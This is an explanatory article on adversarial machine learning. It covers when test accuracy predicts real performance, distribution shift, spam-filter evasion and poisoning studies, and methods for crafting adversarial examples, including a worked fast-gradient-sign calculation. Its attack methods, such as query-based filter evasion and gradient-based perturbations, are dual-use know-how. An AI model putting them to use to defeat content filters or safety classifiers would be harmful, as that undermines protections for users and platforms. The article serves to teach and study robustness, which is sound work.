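# Machine-learning classifiers in benign and adversarial environments

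## What makes an environment benign or adversarial

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels people have given to a set of examples. Engineers then judge the model by how often it is right on further examples of the same kind. This works well when the inputs are produced without regard to the model, but much less well when someone who wants the model to be wrong can influence its inputs. Computer scientists call the study of this situation adversarial machine learning.

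In a car that reads road signs, for example, a camera photographs the road, software crops the image to the sign and rescales it, the classifier outputs a class such as "stop" or "yield", and the control software decides whether to brake. To build the classifier, engineers first choose an architecture, the general form of the model, such as a neural network with a certain number of layers. Training then sets the parameters, the numbers inside that form, to keep errors on the labelled examples small. A model with enough parameters can do this by memorising the examples, so engineers hold some of them back from training as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

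Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, ran this procedure on real signs. They took 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes from about ten hours of video recorded by day on German roads in 2010. Each physical sign supplied 30 images as the car approached it, and the researchers put all 30 in either the training set or the test set, so that the test would not contain near-copies of training images. The best entry in their competition, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly. The human volunteers averaged 98.84%, and the best of them reached 99.22%.

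### What a test score predicts

Call the classifier f, and let D be a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its true class. D describes how often the car meets each kind of sign, at each distance and in each light. The ordinary risk of f is the probability that it errs on a pair drawn from D:

R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody knows D, so nobody can calculate R(f). What engineers can calculate is r, the fraction of errors on n test examples, which is one minus the accuracy. The step from r to R(f) rests on the i.i.d. assumption ("independent and identically distributed"): the inputs in training, in the test and in use are all independent draws from the same D. If so, each test image is like one toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R(f), and the fraction of errors settles near R(f) as the tosses accumulate. A standard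 result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ r + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For the road signs, r is 0.54% and n is 12,630. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) the margin is 1.1 percentage points, so the risk should be no more than about 1.6%. This bound is somewhat too low, because 30 pictures of one sign are not independent. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single overexposed sign produced more than 15% of the committee's errors. If we count the 421 physical signs in the test set as the draws, rather than the images, the margin grows to about 6 points. The formula also assumes that the classifier was fixed before the test. As *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) points out, it does not automatically give a guarantee when the same sample was used both to fit and to evaluate the model.

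Within those limits, the result holds for any D and any classifier, and the engineers don't need to understand either. This is a large part of why the field relies on it so heavily. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on whether it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

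But this assumes that the inputs in use come from the distribution D. Snow, night or another country's signs can already weaken that assumption, and any such difference is called distribution shift. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) pointed out that the assumption also implicitly excludes a person who alters the distribution on purpose, during training or afterwards. Their example is a stop sign altered so that a car's classifier outputs "yield". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) had made much the same criticism of the assumption, which they call stationarity, in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. They noted that the usual methods of training and cross-validation both depend on it.

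An adversary replaces D in the formula with another distribution, D′, and can put all the weight of D′ on inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The risk can then be 100% under D′ even though it is half a percent under D. The committee of networks misread about 68 test images. Such errors are a rare nuisance to a driver, who meets them spread over thousands of signs, but someone who wants the car to fail needs only one of these images and can show it to the car every time.

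The adversary also does not have to limit inputs to road signs. A classifier with 43 classes normally has to assign one of them to any picture, including a picture of a pizza. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, describes an insurer's model with three outputs (high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, low risk) that receives the records of a patient who is merely nearsighted. Even a model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would have no correct output available.

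### Gain, influence and reaction

An environment is benign when nobody chooses or alters inputs to cause errors. It is adversarial when someone gains from the classifier's errors and can influence its inputs. It is fully adversarial when that person can also change the inputs in response to what the model does.

Graffiti caused a few of the errors in the German test. The people who sprayed those signs influenced the input, but they gained nothing from a misreading and had no more reason to produce a hard image than an easy one. Sprayed signs appear in the test set about as often as on the road, so the score already reflects their effect. An investor who has bet against the carmaker's shares gains from every misread sign, but the score remains valid as long as he cannot change what the camera photographs.

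An environment is more adversarial when the person influencing the inputs also reacts to the classifier. Suppose a homeowner, tired of fast traffic, put up a home-made "30" sign years before any car could read one. He gains if cars take it for real, and he has influenced the input, so the environment is mildly adversarial. Engineers can photograph signs like his, add them to the training and test sets, and measure performance accurately, because the sign doesn't change. But if he watches which cars slow down and repaints the sign until they all do, no collection of old photographs will represent what he puts up next. The input distribution now depends on the classifier f, and is written D(f). The test measured the risk of f under the original distribution D, but the car now faces the risk of f under D(f). If the engineers retrain and install a new model f′, the distribution changes again,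 to D(f′).

Papernot adapts Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim about measures that become targets, to say that "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable." He names machine translation and Go as successful applications in which the usual assumption is valid. Translation fits, but Go seems an odd choice, since the program's opponent gains from its mistakes, chooses half the moves and can study its play.

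An adversary can have good motives. A dissident who gets a text past a censor's filter is an adversary in the same sense as a fraudster, and so is a researcher whose job is to find faults.

### The same model in two places

The conditions all concern the people around the model, not its architecture, training data or accuracy. So "benign" and "adversarial" describe a deployment, and the same model can be deployed in both kinds of environment.

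Suppose a family uses an image classifier with a "weapon" class to sort holiday photos. Occasionally it puts a photo of a toy pistol from a carnival in the wrong album, and nobody benefits from the error. An online marketplace uses the same model to block advertisements for forbidden weapons. Here the seller profits when an advertisement gets through. The seller also chooses the photograph, quickly learns whether the site has accepted it, and can crop it, relight it and try again if it was rejected. The model's accuracy on the test set is the same in both settings. For the family, it is a fair estimate of how often photos will be misfiled. For the marketplace, it is at best an estimate of how the filter will perform on sellers who aren't trying to evade it, but the filter was installed to stop those who are.

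A deployment can also change from benign to adversarial while the model stays the same. Lowd and Meek (2005) observed in *Adversarial Learning* that the incentive to defeat classifiers increases as they become more widely deployed. Attacking a road-sign classifier is hardly worth the trouble when it runs in a dozen test cars, but it might be when it runs in ten million. A judgement that an environment is benign therefore needs revisiting as the product becomes more widely used.

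### Interference during training

In a poisoning attack, the adversary plants training examples that teach the model something false, and may then not need to alter the inputs later. Spam filters are vulnerable because they learn from incoming mail, which anyone can send. In a dictionary attack, the spammer sends messages full of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it counts ordinary words against legitimate mail as well. In experiments on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled email, Nelson found that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter unusable, and that a well-informed attack on a particular email could keep it out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. Defences against poisoning largely concern where data come from and who may add to them. Accordingly, the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists poisoning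 separately from evasion, in which the adversary leaves the trained model unchanged and manipulates the inputs it receives in use. The discussion from here on covers evasion.

### Spam filters and the first arms race

Evasion was a problem in spam filtering well before it was one in road-sign recognition. The standard filter of the early 2000s, naive Bayes, gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the sum of its words' weights passes a threshold. These filters worked well at first, but then spammers began to break up telltale words with punctuation and pad their messages with innocent ones.

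Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between two players. The designer chooses a filter, and the spammer chooses a rule for altering spam messages but cannot alter other people's mail. The designer scores for correct classifications and loses for errors, above all for blocking legitimate mail. The spammer scores for each spam message delivered, minus a penalty for the alterations. The penalty matters because a spammer will not disguise a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Dalvi and colleagues also saw that existing methods for data that drift over time did not solve the problem, because those methods allow the data to change, but not in response to the classifier.

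The ideal solution to the game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon alone. Finding one was computationally infeasible in general, so the analysis covers only one move for each side. The spammer, facing an ordinary naive Bayes filter, finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the message's sum of weights below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The designer expects this and has the filter calculate the probability that each incoming message began as a different spam message and was then disguised.

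The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. On unaltered mail, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.7%. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per message, naive Bayes missed all 481 spam messages, but its overall accuracy was still 83.3% because most of the mail was legitimate. A filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 under the same attack. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adjusted filter missed 164.

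These recoveries are impressive, but the assumptions strongly favor the designer. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer does not suspect that the designer has adjusted the filter. When the word-adding game ran for many rounds, it never settled. Spammers overused innocent words until those words became signs of spam, then dropped them, and the words became innocent again. As this cycle repeated, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

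Lowd and Meek removed the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their adversary can only send test messages and observe which ones get through. This is often enough, because the adversary needs only one message that passes with few word changes, not a reconstruction of the whole filter. For filters that add up weights, as naive Bayes does, they proved that the adversary can use a reasonable (polynomial) number of queries to find a message needing at most twice the minimum number of word changes. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, over half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum. The typical number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. That is a lot of test email, but perhaps not for a spammer who plans to send ten million messages.

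Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them by a different training method. When both filters were adjusted to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam, so it was clearly better by the usual standard. But a spammer who could send test messages needed to add only 9 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter had given a few words very large negative weights, and those are the words a spammer looks for. Without test messages, it was the harder filter to get past, requiring 149 words compared with 112 for naive Bayes. Which filter is preferable therefore depends on what the people sending the mail can do, and can't be determined from scores on unaltered mail.

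Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. After they retrained both filters on disguised messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The experiment was preliminary, and the remedy depends on the designer being faster than the spammer, which they "assume (and hope!)" is true.

By 2006, spammers were putting their text into images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers added software to extract the text, and spammers added visual noise that defeated the software. Researchers then turned to classifiers trained on the images' visual features. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues are unsure how much the classifiers contributed, since images also took spammers longer to generate and more bandwidth to send than text.

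## Accidental change and deliberate change in the inputs

A road-sign classifier can begin to fail without anyone intending it, for example when the carmaker switches to a cheaper camera, the first fog of autumn arrives, or the company starts selling the car abroad. Each of these is a distribution shift, and formally so is an attack. But an adversary looks for the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whereas fog occurs independently of the classifier. Fog is as likely to cover a sign that the model reads easily as one that it tends to misread, and it does not come back thicker where a car made a mistake.

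The simplest accidental change is covariate shift, in which the frequency of each image, P(X), changes but the probability of each class given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. Fog makes grey, low-contrast pictures more common, but a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. Using the classifier in another country can reduce its accuracy more. If the new country has far more roundabouts, the mix of classes changes (label shift). If it uses a familiar-looking sign for a different rule, P(Y|X) changes (concept shift), and the old labels are wrong there. In all these cases, engineers can label new images and measure the accuracy again, since neither the weather nor the road authorities react to the classifier.

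### Tests with natural shifts and damaged images

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test for image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a second test set just like the first. They took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, paid online workers to check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could account for about one point of the drop.

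Scores probably fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, not because researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test set. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the old scores almost exactly. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most tuning. But the order of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers do not generalise reliably "even in the benign environment of a carefully controlled reproducibility experiment." Still, the old test would usually have identified the better of two models, whereas Lowd and Meek's spam filters swapped ranks once the spammer could send test messages.

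Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the pictures instead of replacing them. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. If c is a corruption, the score is an average:

corruption robustness = average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y).

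They contrasted this with the worst case over small changes tailored to the classifier. With δ for the change and ε for the largest change allowed, the worst-case score is

robust accuracy = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ no larger than ε).

A classifier's average and worst-case scores can differ greatly. If there are ten possible changes and the classifier fails on each image under exactly one of them, its average score is 90% and its worst-case score is zero.

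The error rate on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 43.5% with AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, to 23.9% with the later ResNet-50. Errors on corrupted pictures also fell, to about 77% of AlexNet's. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the number of additional errors caused by corruption had hardly changed, so the newer network did better on corrupted pictures mainly because it did better on all pictures.

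Models trained on huge collections of web images later scored much higher on ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) doubt that this shows better generalisation. The web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C may no longer be a shift for models trained on them. They therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or breaking it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models, along with 19 people in a darkened laboratory, on 16 broad classes. Most models did much worse than on ImageNet-C, and their scores varied widely. The best models matched or beat the best people, although people had outperformed models in earlier comparisons of this sort.

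Robustness to accidental change also varies with the type of change. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger ResNets were more robust to shift than smaller ones, but the ranking of different architectures depended on the corruption tested. Progress continues in fairly small steps. The method in *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), which adapts a model to unlabelled images as they arrive, beat the strongest comparable method by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four variants of ImageNet, including the re-collected photographs and a set of sketches. Adapting to incoming images makes good sense when the change is accidental, as with fog, but it is riskier when an adversary supplies the images and so controls what the model adapts to.

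### Whether these gains help against an attack

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether image classifiers that cope well with accidental changes also cope well with an adversary. They measured the accuracy of 326 models under two standard attacks, on ImageNet-C (which includes corruptions such as blur and snow), and on images in unfamiliar styles such as sketches and silhouettes, always as a fraction of the model's clean accuracy. Robustness to attack had no statistically significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or to unfamiliar styles. With 326 models, a rank correlation of only about 0.11 would have been significant, so any overall relationship is very weak.

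Some changes in training even push the scores in opposite directions:

| Change from a standard model | Under attack | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from images paired with text | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| "A1", a long modern training recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Learning first from unlabelled images, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |

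The models that learned from images and text lost essentially nothing on unfamiliar styles, but did worse than standard models under attack. The A1 figures are surprising in both directions for a method that wasn't designed with attacks in mind, and relying on them alone would be rash. The encouraging result is in the last row, where all three scores rose, although the gain on corrupted images was not statistically significant.

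Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already got around, still made a network's outputs substantially more stable under ordinary disturbances.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests robustness to distribution shift, although it calls the altered images "attacks". These were random disturbances, geometric masks, pasted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic renditions. The same list was applied to every model, and no attack was adapted to a particular classifier. Across 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, the attacks succeeded less often against models with more training data and more parameters. On the fitted line, the success rate drops from about 36% at the small end of the data range to 23% at the large end, though part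 of that drop is due to model size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. These results agree with the other shift benchmarks and do not contradict the findings above.

One of their side experiments is more informative about adversaries. They retrained ResNet-50 networks on masked images, and the networks then handled masks of new shapes but not masks in new colours. Retraining would be a decent repair if masks occurred by accident and always in the same few colours, but an adversary would switch to a colour that was not in the training images.

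### Random signs and chosen signs

The difference between the effects of accidental and deliberate changes is easiest to calculate for a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs that is compared with a threshold, as in naive Bayes. An image has d inputs, three per pixel if it is in colour. For simplicity, suppose that every weight has the same size m, with some positive and some negative, and that every input changes by the same small amount ε, up or down. Each change then moves the score up or down by εm.

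If the directions are random, as with noise in a camera sensor, most of these movements cancel. The total is a sum of d independent terms, each equal to +εm or −εm. Its mean is zero and its variance is d(εm)², so the typical movement, one standard deviation, is

random signs: εm√d.

An adversary who knows the signs of the weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Nothing cancels, and the score moves by

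chosen signs: εmd.

The ratio between them is √d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so the ratio is about 55. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, d is 150,528 and the ratio is 388.

In both cases every input has changed by the same amount, so a person may see the two altered pictures as equally close to the original. Suppose that in the larger image a chosen change of one brightness level per input, on the usual scale of 256, is just enough to cross the threshold. Random changes would have to be about 388 levels per input to have the same typical effect, which is more than the scale contains.

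Random noise is also unlikely to produce the right pattern by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that random signs move the score at least a tenth as far as chosen signs is at most e^(−d/200). That is less than 1 in 4 million for the small image and less than 1 in 10^326 for the large one. A tester could test the classifier on noisy copies of the large image for a lifetime without finding a change that an adversary can calculate directly from the weights.

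This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which explains that many tiny changes to the input can add up to one large change in the output. Equal weights favour the adversary most. In general, the ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is at most √d, and it falls to 1 when only one weight is nonzero. For weights that follow a bell curve, it is about 0.8√d, or 310 for the larger image, so the conclusion does not depend on assuming equal weights.

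*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the relation between random and worst-case noise from linear classifiers to nonlinear ones, such as neural networks. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found that bounds based on the distance to the decision boundary predicted well how much random noise image networks could tolerate. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still vulnerable to attack, a result that *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) recounts from earlier work. Experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as d grows, but researchers don't yet know whether geometry or the networks' architecture is mainly responsible.

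### Trying again

An adversary who knows nothing about the weights still has one advantage over an accident, which is persistence. Suppose the marketplace's filter wrongly accepts a forbidden advertisement once in 10,000 attempts, so p = 0.0001. A seller who makes n independent attempts gets at least one advertisement through with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−pn).

For 10,000 attempts this is 63%, and for 30,000 it is 95%. Half of all such sellers would succeed within about 6,900 attempts.

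The rejections cost the seller little if software does the uploading, and he can post the one successful photograph again tomorrow from another account.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the filter always gives the same output for the same image, uploading one photograph 10,000 times counts as one attempt, and uploading 10,000 slightly cropped copies counts as somewhere between one and 10,000. The site can also limit the number of attempts, and with a limit of 100, the seller's chance of success is about 1%. But a seller who learns from each rejection, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did, has a better chance than the formula gives. Blind repetition would not find the chosen signs in a large image, because the odds are so small that no practical number of attempts would be enough.

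### Cases near the border

A teenager who sprays his name on a stop sign may accidentally cause cars to misread it. Someone else could use a computer to work out the same pattern and spray it on another sign so that cars don't brake. Photographs of the two signs could be identical, pixel for pixel, so the image alone doesn't reveal whether there is an adversary, and any classifier that reads one sign correctly also reads the other correctly. The difference is that only the second person will work out a new pattern once the city cleans the sign or engineers add it to the training set. An accident can also become an attack. If someone notices that cars ignore the teenager's sign and copies his name onto others for that reason, the environment has become adversarial, even though nobody designed the pattern to fool cars.

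Job applicants who tailor their documents to a screening model are harder to categorize as benign or adversarial. They are an example of strategic classification, in which people change their own inputs, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision from a classifier. An applicant weighs the better prospects from each version of a document against the trouble of writing it, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer weighed the drawbacks of each alteration. But not all applicants want the model to be wrong. An unqualified applicant who copies phrases from the job advertisement gains from an error and is an adversary. A qualified applicant who rewrites a plain résumé because the model would have rejected it is trying to get a correct decision. An applicant who takes a course in order to list it has changed his true class as well as his résumé.

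All of these applicants are reacting to the classifier, though, so old résumés stop being a fair test of it even if most applicants are honest. Suppose 100 applicants used to mention a certain software package, and 80 of them could use it. Then an advice website recommends mentioning it, and 300 people who can't use it add the phrase. Among applicants who mention the package, the share who can use it falls from 80% to 20%. The phrase is now much weaker evidence of skill, which means P(Y|X) has changed and this is not covariate shift.

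Such changes are routine in computer security. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, point out that the data keep changing as new attacks and technologies appear, and that adversaries' behaviour can alter the proportions of the classes. Researchers who mix old and new samples before dividing them into training and test sets get inflated scores, because the model trains on attacks that would still have been in the future. Arp and colleagues advise taking time into account when splitting the data. That removes the inflation, but the test data can only capture how adversaries reacted to earlier systems, since nobody has yet reacted to a filter that is still in the laboratory.

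Researchers also sometimes choose test questions because models get them wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested large language models, which write answers instead of picking from fixed classes, but the selection raises the same issue. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants, kept those that at least one model in a slightly larger panel got wrong, and ended up with 136 families of four questions.

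The environment was mildly adversarial for the models on the panel, because people were looking for their errors and kept what they found. It was much less adversarial for the 18 models in the published results, because 16 of them came out after the collection was complete and their answers influenced only the final pruning. ImageNet-A is similar. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes it as 7,500 real photographs that are hard for standard models such as ResNet-50. A score on a collection like this doesn't estimate everyday accuracy, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't measure performance against a persistent adversary, because the questions stay the same however well a model does.

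The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. (Individual human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right.) When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%. Small error rates add up over 16 answers, but less than they would if the errors were independent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. With independent errors, it would have answered all 16 correctly in only 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4% because its errors mostly recur on the same questions. It answered 97.5% of individual questions correctly all four times. If failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, that would give 90.4% of families, which is close to the actual figure. Someone looking for this model's errors would therefore gain little by repeating a question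 and much more by rewording it.

The same wording can also cause many models to fail. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, and only 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Someone who found the variant by testing one model could have used it against most of the others.

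## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An adversary who knows the signs of a classifier's weights can shift thousands of inputs by one brightness level each and so change the output. The altered image is an adversarial example. To define the term for any classifier f, take an image x that f assigns to its true class y. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

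and a person would still put the altered image in class y. As in the formula for robust accuracy, δ is the change to the image (the perturbation) and ε is the largest change allowed (the perturbation budget). The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of the perturbation's size. Every input of x + δ also has to stay between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), or it would not be a valid image.

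This describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a class t and needs f(x + δ) = t. An adversary who wants a car to miss a stop sign can settle for nearly any misreading, but one who wants the car to speed up needs it to read the sign as a particular speed limit. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives separate results for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target.

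### Norms and budgets

Most of this research uses one of three norms to measure the size of a change. L0 is the number of pixels that change, by any amount. L2 is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single input value.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. If one black pixel turns white in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, its three inputs each change by 1, so L0 is 1, L2 is √3 or 1.73, and L∞ is 1, the highest value it can take. If all 3,072 inputs instead move by 8 brightness levels out of 255, L0 is 1,024 (every pixel in the image) and L∞ is only 0.031, but L2 is 1.74, almost the same as for the single pixel.

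The second change uses the full budget of ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. An image file normally stores each input as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the scale from 0 to 1. Under this budget, an input stored as 120 can become any whole number from 112 to 128. That makes 17 possible values per input and roughly 10^3,780 possible images, which is too many to check.

### Why the true class has to stay the same

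If someone repaints a stop sign as a yield sign, a classifier that outputs "yield" is right. The definition therefore has to include what a person would see, and the budget is only a rough substitute for that. A budget of ε = 0.5 in the L∞ norm is too generous, because an adversary could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could be right about all of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used half that budget, 0.25, for handwritten digits, on the grounds that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits. A budget can also be too strict. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may change many inputs by far more than 8 levels, but nobody would name the object differently. Carlini and Wagner treat the norms as reasonable approximations of what people notice and leave the search for a better measure to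 others.

A classifier can also make the opposite error, keeping its label when an image has changed too much for people to recognise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs heavily while preserving the classifier's original label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a neural network still gave every image its original label at an L2 distance of 16, with confidence close to 100%. That distance is about nine times the largest that a budget of 8/255 allows. In a small pilot, five volunteers recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs but only 8% of those altered to that distance, which was one correct answer in 12. A separately trained network still labelled 49% of the altered images correctly, so some trace of the objects evidently remained.

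These images are not adversarial examples under the definition, because f(x + δ) = y and the perturbation is far over budget. Whether the network made an error depends on the true class of an unreadable picture. If the true class is whatever stood in front of the camera, the network is right and the volunteers are wrong. If it is what people see in the altered image, the picture no longer has a class, and the network's confidence is as unjustified as it would be for an object outside all its classes. The second reading fits better with a definition that already relies on human judgement. On that reading, the definition covers classifiers that respond too much to small changes but misses those that respond too little to large ones. Borji found that a network trained to resist ordinary attacks was just as likely to keep its labels, so high robust accuracy wouldn't reveal the second fault.

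### Searching for the smallest perturbation

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which changes to make to an image. The adversary mainly uses the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to a specified class. Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes with each parameter. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image instead, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

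Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and looked for the closest image that a network would assign to a chosen class t:

minimise ‖δ‖ in the L2 norm, subject to f(x + δ) = t.

This is hard to solve directly. The output f jumps from one class to another, so until it jumps, it gives no hint about which direction to try. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

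minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t).

The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second pulls it towards t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Repeating the search with different values of c produced a small perturbation that worked.

The method worked on every network tested. For six small models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, reducing accuracy to zero took typical changes of between 0.058 and 0.14 per pixel. The network that needed only 0.058, about 15 brightness levels, misread just 1.6% of ordinary digits. The model that needed 0.14 was a linear classifier that misread 20% of them, so the hardest model to fool was also the least accurate. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two brightness levels, and it classified all the published examples as "ostrich", whatever they originally showed.

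Carlini and Wagner kept the same general form but changed the penalty. A network first calculates a raw score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. When a network is confident, its probabilities hardly react to small changes in the image, so a loss based on them provides almost no gradient at the start of the search. They found that one such gradient was about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search therefore made it overshoot later. Working with the raw scores Z avoids this problem:

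penalty = max( highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ ).

The penalty stops falling once t's score exceeds every other class's score by the margin κ. With κ = 0, t only has to score highest, and a larger κ produces an image that the network misclassifies more confidently. In a comparison on digits with random targets, the search always succeeded with the score-based penalty, but only about half the time with three alternatives based on probabilities. It also always succeeded with the loss that earlier researchers had used, but produced perturbations about 25% larger.

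Carlini and Wagner also accounted for rounding, which most earlier work had ignored. The search treats brightness as continuous, but image files store whole numbers, and rounding can undo a very small perturbation. They rounded every image before counting it as a success, and where rounding had made the attack fail, they adjusted pixels one at a time until it worked again.

A search under the L0 norm involves choosing which pixels to change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, calculated how each pixel affects every output and repeatedly picked the pixels that most raised the target class's output while lowering the others. They got digits classified as any chosen class with 97% success by changing an average of 4% of the pixels, about 32 of 784. Carlini and Wagner instead began with all pixels free to change and repeatedly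 ruled out the least useful ones. They needed to change 16 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 45 or more when they ran the earlier method.

### One gradient-sign step

The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixes the budget first and takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the true class y).

Each input value moves by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. This takes only one gradient calculation, whereas the search above needs hundreds or thousands.

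In a small worked example, a logistic classifier has 100 inputs, 50 with a weight of +0.1 and 50 with −0.1, and adds a constant of 1.0. Every input starts at 0.5, so the weighted inputs cancel and the score is 1.0. The classifier converts a score s into a probability p for the true class with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives 0.73 here.

The loss is −ln p, and its gradient for an input with weight w is −(1 − p)w, which is −0.027 for the positive weights and +0.027 for the negative ones. The method uses only the signs of these gradients. With ε = 0.2, the 50 inputs with positive weights fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and the other 50 rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Each change lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, for a total of 2.0. The new score is −1.0, which gives the true class a probability of 0.27, so the classifier now outputs the wrong class. Any ε above 0.1 would have been enough. Changing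 each input by 0.2 in a random direction would typically have moved the score by only 0.2.

For a logistic classifier, no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget increases the loss more, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a logistic classifier that distinguished images of handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25.

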